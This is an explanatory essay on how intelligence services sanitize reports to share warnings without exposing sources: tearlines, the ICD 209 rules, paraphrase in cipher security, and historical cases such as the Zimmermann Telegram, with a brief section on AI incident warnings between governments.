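# Tearlines, sanitization and write-to-release practice in intelligence sharing

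## What can a warning reveal besides its content?

Much of the information that intelligence services collect in secret has no value until somebody outside the service acts on it, such as when a police force closes a station or an allied navy reroutes a convoy. Services therefore need ways to pass on what they know without showing how they know it. Their officers cut identifying details from a report, reword it, or separate a shareable portion from the rest, and they label documents with the countries that may receive them. Allies routinely share intelligence this way, and rivals occasionally do when both face the same danger.

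The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 illustrates the problem. The United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba and needed other governments to believe it. President Kennedy authorised Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, to confront the Soviet side with photographs from U-2 spy planes. American and British officials were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for them, but they kept his role secret. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the world learned of it only later. Washington could not have repeated Penkovsky's information and explained why it believed him without revealing that its source was a Soviet officer.

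Practitioners call the people, devices and techniques behind a report its sources and methods. The actionable content is what a recipient needs to act, such as the threat, the target, the time and the protective step. A station manager can decide whether to evacuate without knowing the sources and methods. But even with the source's name removed, the actionable content is still a clue to where it came from.

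### Four kinds of exposure

Suppose a service warns a foreign government that an armed group will attack a particular railway station on Friday, and the group hears of the warning. The group can learn several things besides that its plan has failed.

The group may find the particular source. If only five people knew the date, it has five suspects. If the date came up in only one phone call, it knows which line to stop using. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson trace how targets respond to different kinds of collection. In a draft of its theory chapter, they note that a human source may face expulsion, prison or death, that people who discover an intercept change their channels, and that a government that sees a photograph of its own site can move or cover what is there.

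A warning can also expose a general capability by revealing that a certain kind of activity or communication can be observed at all. If the group had discussed the attack only over an encrypted messaging service, everyone else with something to hide on that service now has a reason to leave it, so the damage spreads to targets unrelated to the warning. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a government that publishes satellite photographs of one country's concealed nuclear site, after which other states with similar plans may put their own facilities underground.

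A warning can also reveal the limits of a capability. If it names the railway station but not the airport, a group planning to attack both learns that half of its plan is still secret. In March 1963 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reviewed how much the government had revealed about its intelligence work on Cuba, from initial collection to its role in policy. The office wrote in a memorandum, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." A target that learns which mistakes exposed it can also work out which of its precautions worked.

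A warning also reveals that the sender has the information. Carnegie and Carson recount that during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed evidence of mass graves. Serbian leaders then had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. They only needed to know that somebody had found the site, not how the drone or its camera worked.

Editing reduces some of these exposures more than others. An officer can protect a particular source by deleting a name or a telling phrase, and can obscure a capability or its limits by making a date or location less exact, though this makes the warning less useful to the recipient who has to act on it. But no edit can hide the fact that the sender knows about the threat, because the warning itself reveals it. To conceal that too, a government has to make the information seem to come from someone else or withhold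 the warning.

### What a lost source costs

Some of the damage is irreversible. If an agent is killed, the service loses that source permanently. When a manufacturer repairs a software flaw, collection that depends on the flaw ends against every user of that software at once. A former US official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, endanger relationships with foreign governments and get people killed.

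The foreign relationships belong on that list because a warning may rest on information that another country's service shared. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* (2019) counts the compromise of sensitive sources among the risks to America's partners. If a partner's agent disappears after Washington has shared that partner's report with others, the partner will probably be slower to send the next one.

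Other losses can be recovered, but only with money and time. Carnegie and Carson attribute much of the reluctance to share to the massive expense of developing new sources. They also cite a second memorandum, from March 1963, in which the Director of Central Intelligence told colleagues that the public disclosures about Cuba had impaired the country's ability to collect intelligence. He reported this damage even though the photographs had won the diplomatic argument.

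The damage a disclosure does depends on whether the target can and will adapt. Carnegie and Carson point out that a state may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but lack the money to move them underground. A target may also already know of the collection method, or a leak or technical advance may be about to reveal it anyway. In these cases secrecy protects little, and an agency that invokes "sources and methods" by reflex will withhold warnings it could have given with little harm.

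### The vocabulary of secrecy

Most of the terms that follow come from American practice. Classification is the official decision that information needs protection, and at what level. *EO 13526*, an executive order President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. The levels are Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for serious damage and Confidential for damage. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so an official may be unable to confirm to a foreign colleague something both have read in a newspaper. Under the order, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of information from a foreign government causes damage.

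These rules rest on presidential authority much more than on statute. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), Lauren Harper names nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs, as the most notable exception. A president who wanted to warn another country quickly could therefore change or waive most of the rules without asking Congress.

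The agency that produced a piece of intelligence, called the originator, keeps a say over who may receive it. Harper reports that in 2017, the last year for which figures exist, agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which a new document inherits the classification of an older one. Most people who handle a secret therefore did not make it secret and cannot lift the restriction themselves. According to Harper, it is not uncommon for the State Department to approve a document for declassification and for the CIA to then insist that it stay secret.

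A single report can pass through all the remaining steps. If a Top Secret report quotes an intercepted call, an officer sanitizes it by removing the quotation and everything else that points to the intercept. The originator agrees that the remaining text needs only Secret protection and downgrades it. Downgrading lowers the classification, while declassification would remove it. A diplomat may then disclose the text to a counterpart in a foreign ministry by reading it aloud or letting the counterpart look at it. Leaving a copy behind is also release, which matters because the recipient's analysts can study the copy at leisure, compare it with later messages, forward it or lose it to a thief.

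US policy favours sharing in principle. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the governing directive, the government shares intelligence with foreign governments when the law allows it and the national interest clearly calls for it, for a specific purpose and usually for a limited time. The directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 403*, instructs agencies to produce reports at a level fit for foreign disclosure or release and to keep restrictive markings to the minimum necessary. Drafting this way from the start is known as write-to-release, and it avoids hurried editing when a warning is already due. Some reports also carry a tearline, which the National Intelligence University (2024) describes as a portion approved for disclosure that gives an actionable warning while protecting sensitive sources.

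### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie, of Columbia University, and Carson, of the University of Chicago, have given the most systematic account of why governments stay silent about things they would like others to know. They define sensitive information as private information that, if widely circulated, would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the discloser. Under this definition, even a fact that looks dull can be sensitive because of how others would act on it.

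A state decides whether to disclose by weighing an incrimination benefit against an adaptation cost. The incrimination benefit is the political gain from showing that a rival has broken a rule, or that the state itself or a friend has not. The adaptation cost is the harm that follows when others adjust to what they have learned. A state keeps quiet if it would gain nothing from disclosure and publishes if it would lose nothing. It faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma only when there is both a benefit and a cost.

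In 1978, the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson report that US officials recognised in internal debates that publicity would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but withheld the information anyway. Telling only close allies would have done limited good. In Carnegie and Carson's illustration, Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Sanitization partly solves this problem, but a state that removes its evidence also gives doubters less reason to believe it.

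A government may also hide a violation to protect the rule that was broken. In an earlier study, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken international rules, because it shows that more states are breaking them than previously thought and makes each violation look more threatening to neighbouring states. Outsiders cannot tell from a single case, such as Pakistan, whether a government kept silent to protect the rule or its sources.

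Their remedy for the dilemma is an international organisation that can receive the secret evidence in confidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. They tested this idea on the IAEA. Until the early 1990s the agency mainly verified what its members declared about their own nuclear activities. After inspectors discovered Iraq's clandestine weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from some members about others. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) compares the periods before and after the agency improved its protection of secrets, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. It reports that as protection grew stronger, states shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. According to the review in *Briefly Noted* (2021), the agency once used American intelligence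 to insist on visits to additional sites in Iran.

The result is good evidence that governments share more when they trust the recipient to keep a secret. The claim about fewer suspected facilities is harder to establish. The reforms came just after the Cold War ended and the Iraqi programme came to light, and either event could have changed both how much states shared and how many of them sought a bomb. According to the paper, the end of the Cold War also helped make the reforms possible. Even with controls for many other influences, a before-and-after comparison of one agency leaves some doubt about the cause, and nobody outside a government can count what it chose to withhold.

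States share intelligence selectively. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and according to *Briefly Noted*, this leads to closer scrutiny of non-allies such as Iran and less scrutiny of allies such as Pakistan. The recipient of any warning therefore has reason to ask why it is being told about this danger and not another.

### From violations to AI incidents

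An AI incident warning is a message telling another government that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm. Its detection route is how the sender learned of the incident, such as through a developer's report, the government's own tests, or a spy. This became a practical matter when the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Even a government's own testing may be secret. In June 2026 the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several departments, working partly through the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. An official who learned from such a test that a model could do something dangerous would hold classified information even though no spy had helped obtain it.

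Such a warning also differs from the cases that Carnegie and Carson studied. When the United States briefs the IAEA about Iran, the evidence goes to the agency rather than directly to the state under observation. But an AI incident may begin in a laboratory in the country that needs the warning, and that country's government would have the most to learn from how the sender found out. The United States has sometimes exchanged intelligence with adversaries over narrow shared interests, but the Congressional Research Service calls such exchanges the exception to the norm.

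The sender of a warning, however, only has to give the recipient enough to find the danger and stop it. That may take far less evidence than a war crimes indictment or a vote at the IAEA, because the sender does not have to prove anyone's guilt. The question is which of the techniques examined here, if any, would let a government send that much to another state, in time and in a form the recipient would believe, without exposing the detection route.

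## How is a tearline report written?

A tearline report holds two versions of the same intelligence in one document, separated by a marked line. The restricted version, which includes details of the source, normally appears above the line. The shareable version appears below it, where an officer can detach it and pass it on. *DNI Directive Promotes Use of "Tearline" Documents* (Aftergood, 2012) explains that the name refers to holding back the most sensitive portions so that the rest can be "torn off," literally or figuratively. In *The 9/11 Commission Report* (Terrorism Monitor, 2004), a former CIA officer recalled that the agency ended every terrorist threat report with an unclassified version for people without security clearances, such as police officers and airline employees.

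In the railway station example, the full report might state that a courier for the group met his case officer on Tuesday, that the group's bomb maker had told the courier of a plan to attack the luggage lockers on Friday morning, and that the service considers an attack likely. Below the line, the drafter might write only that an armed group is likely to attack the station's luggage lockers on Friday morning. The drafter leaves out the courier, the bomb maker and the Tuesday meeting, but keeps the lockers because the police need to know where to look, even though that detail could help the group work out who talked.

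The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, explained how tearlines work in *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008). A report can have more than one tearline, and both people and software can read them, so a computer can detach the shareable portion and post it on a less secret network. Each tearline has its own identifier, which lets a reader with the right clearance trace it back to the full report.

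Drafters tend to include too much. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, reminded staff in its in-house newsletter that a sanitized text should contain only what its particular readers need (SIDtoday, *Write Right: Opening the Traffic Fairy's Packages*, 2005). Customers and field representatives kept telling the agency the same thing. Brevity also protects the source, since every unnecessary detail below the line is another possible clue.

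### From the 9/11 Commission to the present rules

Agencies were writing tearlines before Congress took an interest in them. The former CIA officer wrote that his agency had used them for years, and SIDtoday's *Tear-Line Reporting Seminar* (2004) advertised a two-hour class for NSA reporters and managers that June.

A month later the 9/11 Commission published its final report. *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganising the government, describes how the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, in January 2000. The agency had not distributed it, and nobody asked for it. The commissioners blamed a system in which readers had to show a "need to know" before an agency would share anything. This works only if someone knows in advance who will need the information. Officials also had a reason to hold back, because they could be punished for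 sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

The commissioners proposed that agencies separate the data from the sources and methods when they first write a report. The report would begin with the information in the most shareable form that was still meaningful, so this text would exist before anyone knew who might want it. Anyone who needed more could ask for it. The network's rules would determine whether they got it, and each query would leave an audit trail.

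In September 2004 the Director of Central Intelligence, then head of both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, issued guidelines for tearline reporting. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, gave the president 270 days to issue guidelines for providing information in its most shareable form, "such as by using tearlines". The White House (2005) issued them in December 2005, three months late. The requirement first covered only information about terrorism, but Congress added homeland security and weapons of mass destruction in 2007, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Information sharing* section. The act would cover information about a dangerous AI system only if that information fit one of these categories.

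In November 2007, ODNI issued a memorandum on tearlines for unevaluated domestic threat reports. A year later, its *Write for Maximum Utility* covered the drafting of reports as a whole. ODNI described write-to-release as "proactive sanitization" and counted tearlines as one way of doing it. It also encouraged agencies to write the basic version of a report at an ordinary level of classification, with a note for cleared readers that a more secret version existed.

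The 2008 directive went further than write-to-release in one respect. ODNI did not want every report written at the lowest possible classification, because some readers need the definitive assessment, however secret its sources. It asked drafters to find out what each group of readers needed and could legally hold, and to organise the text so that parts could serve other readers later. ODNI accepted that agencies might produce fewer reports as a result.

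ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* replaced that directive in January 2017. It reduced six principles to five and ranked them. The first is knowing the customer, the second is meeting analytic standards, which include telling readers how good the sources are, and the third is making a product reusable by others. A drafter who cannot both describe a source's quality and widen the readership should therefore consider the description first. The 2017 text also has a protective rule that when reports at several classification levels contain similar information of similar credibility, the drafter should use the one at the lowest level. For example, an analyst who can rely on a diplomat's report may not need to mention the intercept that confirmed it.

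### What ICD 209 requires

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 209 sets out the specific rules for tearlines. ODNI issued it on 6 September 2012 to replace the 2004 guidelines and the 2007 memorandum, and it appears to be still in force. In July 2026 it was on the official list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived page that ODNI no longer updates, and on a second list on ODNI's website. An independent list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks many of the directives that ODNI has rescinded or withdrawn, and it does not mark ICD 209 or the 2017 version of ICD 208 as either. Both official lists carry a notice that intelligence policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", so the text of ICD 209 could change.

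ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209) requires a report to go out with a tearline if it contains threat information and is marked ORCON, which means no one may pass the information further without the originator's consent. The tearline gives recipients text they can use more freely. ODNI exempts National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily briefing, sensitive series reporting, finished assessments that draw on all sources, and periodic digests, but a recipient may still request a tearline for any of these.

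Other reports with threat information should "generally" have tearlines too, which leaves agencies some discretion. But unevaluated reports that identify particular Americans, targets or locations in the United States, or methods of attack must have an unclassified tearline. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security pass tearlines about terrorism and similar dangers to state and local police and to emergency responders. ODNI does not define "threat information", so an agency would have to decide for itself whether a malfunctioning AI system counted as a threat.

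Drafters may leave eight categories of information out of a tearline:

- details that identify the source, and associated operational information;
- counterintelligence information, which concerns the work of hostile intelligence services;
- information from a foreign government that has attached specific restrictions to it;
- information about covert action;
- information from sensitive liaison sources, meaning sources reached through cooperation with other services;
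- sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which only people admitted to a particular compartment may see;
- information that a court order bars agencies from disseminating;
- anything else that the head of an agency exempts with the prior agreement of the Director of National Intelligence.

A tearline must by definition give the substance of the more restricted report. To satisfy both this definition and the exemption for SCI, a drafter describes the threat but removes whatever connects it to the compartment. The exemption could be very wide, because SCI includes much of what the United States learns from intercepts and satellites. If an agency read it broadly, it could leave the entire content of an intercepted threat out of the tearline, and the duty to write one would mean little.

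Restrictions from a foreign government can be harder to work around. If an ally supplied the report about the station and barred the United States from sharing it further, the American drafter may have nothing to put below the line until the ally agrees to its release.

### Requests and deadlines

Each agency must name a contact point to whom recipients can write if a report has no tearline or they need more than the tearline contains. The request states who will read the text, what they will use it for, and whether the matter is routine or urgent, and the requester must justify any urgency. The originating agency generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. If an agency itself recognises an imminent threat, it must start preparing a tearline immediately.

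Requesters may propose their own wording, but the originator must approve it. Requesters often know better than the originator what a police force or power company needs to know. If the originator refuses a request, it must give its reasons within the same time limits. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and agency heads can refer unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI sets no deadline for either step, so a contested urgent request could take much longer than 24 hours.

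The 24-hour limit applies to imminent threats to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. An official could not invoke it to warn another government of a danger confined to that government's own territory. Separate rules govern any request that involves foreign disclosure or release.

How well the procedure works depends on relations between the agencies. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter who describe sharing across the federal government as slower and at times suspended. The problems emerged amid tensions between ODNI and the CIA. Those tensions have subsided since Tulsi Gabbard resigned as Director of National Intelligence in June 2026, but some of the effects persist. The article does not discuss tearlines, but the director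 is the final level of appeal in disputes over them, and a requester may gain little from appealing when ODNI and the CIA are at odds.

The Department of Homeland Security also draws on tearlines for the public alerts it issues through its National Terrorism Advisory System. Agencies must supply these tearlines by the department's deadline and state the period the information applies to, if they know it. The department issues an "elevated" alert for a credible threat that is general in timing and target, and an "imminent" alert for one that is credible, specific and impending. Aftergood points out that tearlines would suit the public release of documents more widely, but that ICD 209 does not explicitly cover that use.

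### Credibility labels and corrections

Once the drafter has removed the source, the reader needs another way to judge the information. ODNI prescribes two credibility labels for unclassified tearlines on domestic threats. The drafter writes "undetermined" when the agency has too little information to assess the source's credibility, and "potentially credible" when it has a basis for judging the source credible. Tips from volunteers need a label too. Drafters must also add as much context about credibility as they can without revealing sources, methods or operations.

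The two labels convey little about a source. "Potentially credible" could describe the courier after ten years of accurate reporting or a new informant whose first story checks out. Neither label rates the threat itself, since an honest source can repeat a false rumour. In 2008 ODNI mentioned finer methods, including a numerical scale and a sanitized description of the source. A description such as "a person with direct access to the plan" would help the police far more than "potentially credible", but it would also help the group identify the source.

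Some terrorism reports involve a source so sensitive, or affect so many operations, that several agencies have to agree on the wording of the tearline. One agency may know, for instance, that a warning would disrupt one of its own operations. Under ICD 209, any of these agencies can ask the National Counterterrorism Center to convene and chair a meeting, though only for terrorism threats. The agency that asks must share the intelligence with the other agencies concerned, and together they write the tearline and decide who will receive it and how. The disadvantage is that more people see the sensitive report.

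If an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility, or of the context, after sending a tearline, its head must make sure that recipients hear of it in good time. Suppose the service discovers that the courier invented the plot. The police who closed the station need to know, but the service can tell them only if it knows where its tearline went. That is harder when tearlines are written for the broadest possible readership, as ODNI wants. The correction can also expose more than the warning did, because it shows that the service has begun to doubt somebody. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* lists a separate memorandum from 2020 on standards for revising and recalling intelligence products.

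### Matching the classified original

ICD 209 requires the facts and judgments in a tearline to be consistent with the original report. The 2008 and 2017 texts of ODNI's ICD 208 are more exact, both requiring that "facts, judgments, confidence levels, and probabilistic language must be congruent" between a sanitized product and its more highly classified version. Probabilistic language expresses how likely an event is, while a confidence level expresses how well supported that judgment is. An analyst can think an attack likely and still have low confidence because the judgment rests on one untested source.

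Under this rule, a drafter may not use the tearline to manage the reader's reaction. If the original calls the attack likely, the drafter may not call it certain in order to get the station closed, or merely possible in order to avoid a panic. The drafter also may not raise the confidence level to make up for the missing evidence, which is tempting when a sceptical reader has nothing else to go on. The rule also excludes false details that would make the source harder to trace, such as a different station or day. A cover story about where the information came from is hard to reconcile with the rule too, because it would add an untrue fact.

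Drafters can still omit details, and they can probably also make them less precise. "Late this week" is vaguer than "Friday morning" but does not contradict it. Omissions can mislead, however. A tearline that calls an attack likely but omits the original's low confidence makes the warning seem firmer than it is. The requirement to match confidence levels should prevent this, but only if the drafter includes a confidence level.

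A recipient without access to the original cannot check whether the drafter has followed the rule, though a cleared colleague can use the identifier to compare the two texts. A foreign government usually has to trust the sender. A faithful tearline will also repeat any mistake in the original. The rule is useful because people who read different versions should prepare for the same event, and recipients who compare notes should find no contradictions.

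### Is the source part of the meaning?

Critics can object that a report loses part of its meaning when its source is removed. A statement that the group will attack on Friday should be weighed differently if it comes from the bomb maker than if it comes from a prisoner who hopes for early release, but the tearline may read the same in both cases. *An Intel Role Footnote*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a writer with academic training, makes a related complaint about finished analysis. It describes raw reports as generally well evaluated and supported, but says the visible documentation shrank as the product came closer to the officials who would act on it. The essay raises the suspicion of "an undesired but real degradation of the intelligence effort". If that is a problem for cleared officials, it is a greater one for readers who see only the tearline. ODNI acknowledged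 in 2008 that wider distribution can conflict with its own requirement to give readers insight into the quality of sources.

The former CIA officer in Terrorism Monitor was more concerned that a report's content can still reveal its source. He thought this problem had grown since the Cold War, because many officials in a Soviet ministry had access to the same papers, while an Islamist cell might consist of a few friends or relatives.

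He still supported the commission's proposal. He thought officers could sanitize almost any intelligence enough to make the risk acceptably low while keeping the text useful, especially if they knew from the start that they would have to. He wanted an unclassified tearline with every report from a human source, but would have let the CIA's chief of station omit it in rare cases. He gave no figures on how many sources such editing had protected or exposed. The threat reports he knew are also relatively easy to sanitize, because the place, time and method of an attack are often useful without details about the source. A report on what a foreign leader privately intends is harder to sanitize, because its value depends largely on whether the leader really trusted the source.

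The 9/11 Commission's answer to the loss of source detail was that a reader who needs more can ask for it, since the fuller report remains available under the rules of the network. This works reasonably well for an analyst with the right clearance, who can follow the identifier to the original, and a police chief can at least request a fuller tearline. But the reader has to know enough to ask, and the commission itself warned that the questions may never be asked unless experts can find the clues that prompt them.

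A foreign government has no access to that network. It can ask the sender questions, but its questions may show what it knows or fears, and each answer may reveal more about the source. The originator can also refuse to answer. When the recipient is a rival state, the drafter has to assume the text below the line may be all that state ever gets.

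## How can the wording or a cover story hide the source?

A drafter who has to assume that a rival state will study every word below the line usually removes the attribution first. "A clerk in the ministry says the embassy will close" becomes "the embassy will close". This protects the clerk but makes the claim harder to judge. The drafter can also make a time, place or number less precise, because "about forty trucks" could have come from many more people than "forty-three trucks".

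Merging several reports hides which fact came from which source. If an intercept gives the date of a shipment and an informant describes the cargo, a single paragraph can cover both. But the reader then cannot tell which facts are well supported, and the whole text may have to be restricted as tightly as its most secret part. Under the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), any paper that included material from broken enemy ciphers normally fell under the same restrictions as that material. Officers therefore had to keep it apart from other intelligence unless mixing the two was absolutely necessary.

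Citing a less sensitive report of the same facts is often the safest choice, and American drafters are already supposed to do this when the two reports are similarly credible. But there may be no such report, and if there is, it is often vaguer or later than the secret one.

Waiting to report a fact gives other explanations of how it was learned time to become plausible. With the theatre commander's approval, the War Department let officers put facts about the enemy's order of battle (which units it had and where) into ordinary reports once the enemy could reasonably assume that the Allies had learned them in some other way. Waiting is little use for warnings of an imminent attack.

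The last technique is paraphrase, which restates a message in different words and order. It keeps the facts and protects only the original wording. Protecting the wording mattered a great deal to people who worked with ciphers.

### An arms shipment, line by line

Suppose a service intercepts a phone call about a ship called the *Corvina* and wants to warn the police in a foreign port.

| Full report | Shared version | What the police lose |
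|---|---|---|
| In a call intercepted on 8 October, a shipping agent told the captain of the *Corvina* about the plan. | (left out) | They cannot tell whether the information comes from the smugglers or from dockside gossip. |
| The *Corvina* will unload | A small cargo ship will unload | They have to check every small cargo ship in port. |
| forty crates of rifles labelled as pump parts | weapons | They cannot pick out the crates from the freight papers. |
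| at berth 14 | in the eastern docks | They have to watch twelve berths. |
| at 02:00 on 12 October. | on the night of 11 or 12 October. | They have to keep watch for two nights. |
| The agent has bribed the night watchman. | Do not tell port staff about this warning. | They do not know whom to question. |
| We consider this likely. | We consider this likely. | Nothing. |

Each edit seems tolerable alone, but their effects multiply. The police could have watched one berth for an hour. Now they have to watch twelve berths for two nights of ten hours each, or 240 berth-hours, and a small port may not have enough officers. The line about the watchman remains more useful because the drafter has turned a fact into an instruction. The police can follow it without learning who took the bribe, although a sharp reader will guess that somebody did.

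A better version might keep the ship's name and drop almost everything else. If a customs file already connects the *Corvina* with smuggling, the service could write: "Customs records link the *Corvina* to earlier arms shipments. She is likely to be carrying weapons when she docks this week." The police can look up her berth and board her for a routine safety inspection, so they don't need to be told about the hour or the watchman. Both sentences are true, but together they lead the reader to think the warning is based on the customs file.

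### Why cipher clerks insisted on paraphrase

Anyone with a receiver can record an enciphered radio message, and an enemy who later obtains its exact text can compare the two. The simplest kind of cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so one matched word reveals the setting. If DWWDFN stands for ATTACK, each letter has moved three places, and the enemy can read every other message sent with that setting. The ciphers of the 1940s changed the substitution from letter to letter, but a matching text still helped codebreakers break them.

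The U.S. Navy's *Notes on Communication Security* (1943), a booklet for naval personnel, describes how one great power lost one of its most secure ciphers when somebody along the route lowered a message's classification and sent the same text again in a weaker cipher. The enemy had already broken the weaker cipher, so it read the message, compared it with its recording of the first transmission and broke the stronger cipher too. In 1918 the German army issued a new cipher before an offensive in Champagne. One unit had not received it and asked for its orders in the old cipher, which the Allies could read. Headquarters sent them that way, and the Allies were soon reading everything in the new cipher.

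Giving the text to a newspaper or a foreign government creates the same risk. The U.S. Navy therefore required a thorough paraphrase whenever the content of an encrypted message went outside the service. Muffett's blog reproduces a British warning to paraphrase cipher messages before passing them to anyone outside British or Allied government services. The warning exempted messages sent with a one-time pad, which uses each piece of key only once, so knowing the text of one message does not help an enemy read the next.

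A second reason to paraphrase is that if a service publishes the exact words of an intercepted enemy message, the sender will recognise them and replace the cipher. Paraphrasing removes that proof, but the sender may still wonder how anyone knew the contents. According to the U.S. Navy, a British official once remarked on the radio that bad weather over Germany had prevented air raids for several days. The Germans correctly concluded that the British had broken their weather cipher, and they replaced it at once. Rewording the remark would not have helped, because the weather information itself revealed the source.

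The Navy taught officers to paraphrase a message in steps. They changed the order of the sentences, switched verbs between active and passive, moved clauses around and substituted synonyms. They then cut unnecessary words, checked that the length had changed by 15 to 25 percent, and removed the date and anything else that linked the two versions. The War Department's *Elementary Military Cryptography* (1943), an Army training text, advised officers to shorten a message rather than lengthen it, because an expert could strip the padding from an expanded paraphrase and recover almost the original wording.

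The Navy's own example shows how easily paraphrase can change the meaning. In the original, a cruiser "tentatively identified" as one of a certain class has attacked a convoy and damaged two merchant ships, "one seriously by shellfire". In the paraphrase, the cruiser is "believed" to be of that type, and projectiles have "crippled" one ship and damaged the other. A commander might send a tug to a crippled ship but not to a seriously damaged one. The Navy called paraphrase "an evil which sometimes risks more in misunderstanding than it gains in security". Designers now build ciphers to withstand an enemy who holds many matching plain and enciphered texts, so paraphrase today mainly prevents a sender from recognising its own words.

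### The Zimmermann Telegram

In January 1917 Germany was about to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which was likely to bring the United States into the First World War. According to *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017), the Allied blockade and a poor harvest had driven it to this step. On 16 January the foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent secret instructions for the German envoy in Mexico. If the United States entered the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance and German support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

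*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, traces the message's route from Berlin to Mexico City. Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the war, so Germany depended on neutral countries to carry its telegrams. The foreign ministry gave the coded text to the American ambassador in Berlin, who forwarded it to Washington through Copenhagen without being able to read it. Count Bernstorff, the German ambassador in Washington, then sent it to Mexico City in an older code.

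Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, found the Zimmermann telegram while secretly reading American diplomatic traffic. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, Britain then had to hide from Germany that it had broken German codes, hide from the Americans that it was monitoring their cables, and still convince the Americans that the telegram was genuine.

Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved all three problems by getting a second copy. British intelligence bribed an employee of the telegraph company in Mexico City for the version that Bernstorff had forwarded. Room 40 had worked out most of the older code used in that version, so it could fill the gaps in its first reading. The new copy also carried the date and heading added by Bernstorff's embassy, which made it believable that the telegram had been obtained in Mexico.

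Britain held the telegram for more than two weeks, hoping that the submarine campaign alone would bring the Americans in. When it did not, the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, gave the text to the American ambassador in London, Walter Page. On 24 February, Page passed on the British explanation in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. The British said they had obtained a German code early in the war and had been buying copies of Bernstorff's telegrams in Mexico and deciphering them in London, which was why the message had taken so long to arrive. The explanation for the delay was false, but Britain really could read a German code, and it revealed that secret to hide that it was reading American messages. Balfour's government asked the Americans to keep the source secret but did not object to publication.

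The Americans then created their own cover story. They obtained Bernstorff's coded telegram from the telegraph office in Washington, and the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, cabled it to London so that someone at the embassy could decode it personally. The State Department could then say that it had secured the note "from our own people", a defensible claim that left out who had supplied the code. DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet for the Zimmermann Telegram* includes Page's covering letter, which shows that the embassy's Edward Bell decoded it with an official from the Admiralty.

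The Associated Press published the story on 1 March. Lansing told the Senate that the text was genuine but that explaining how the government had acquired it could endanger lives. Zimmermann then acknowledged that he had written it, which settled its authenticity better than any American statement could. Congress declared war about a month later.

*The Zimmermann Telegram* includes a translation of the German investigation report of 4 April 1917, a rare record of how a target reasoned about a cover story. The investigators asked whether the Americans had read the newer code used between Berlin and Washington, read the older one, or bought the text from a traitor. The published version was dated 19 January, when Bernstorff forwarded the telegram, instead of 16 January, which persuaded the investigators that the newer code was safe. They thought the older code was probably safe too, because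 the published text had no gaps, even in names such as Arizona that took several code groups to spell. They also reasoned that if the Americans had routine phrases such as "decipher yourself", they would have printed them to make the text more convincing.

Treason was the remaining explanation. The investigators largely cleared the legation in Mexico, because a second, more urgent telegram sent there had not leaked. They suspected the embassy in Washington, where twelve mid-level officials had access to the file, and took Lansing's remark about endangered lives as support. They had even recorded a rumour that the British had given the Americans a key to the message. Hall had planned for the misleading date, but he could hardly have expected the Germans to misinterpret the missing phrases and the complete text as well.

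### Ultra and the second source

During the Second World War, Ultra was the code word for intelligence from enemy messages sent in high-grade ciphers. The War Department's regulations of July 1944 set common rules for handling it among American and British forces in the Pacific and Asia. A captured document, a prisoner's remark or a careless attack could lead the enemy to change its ciphers, and the Allies would then lose this intelligence about its operations on every front.

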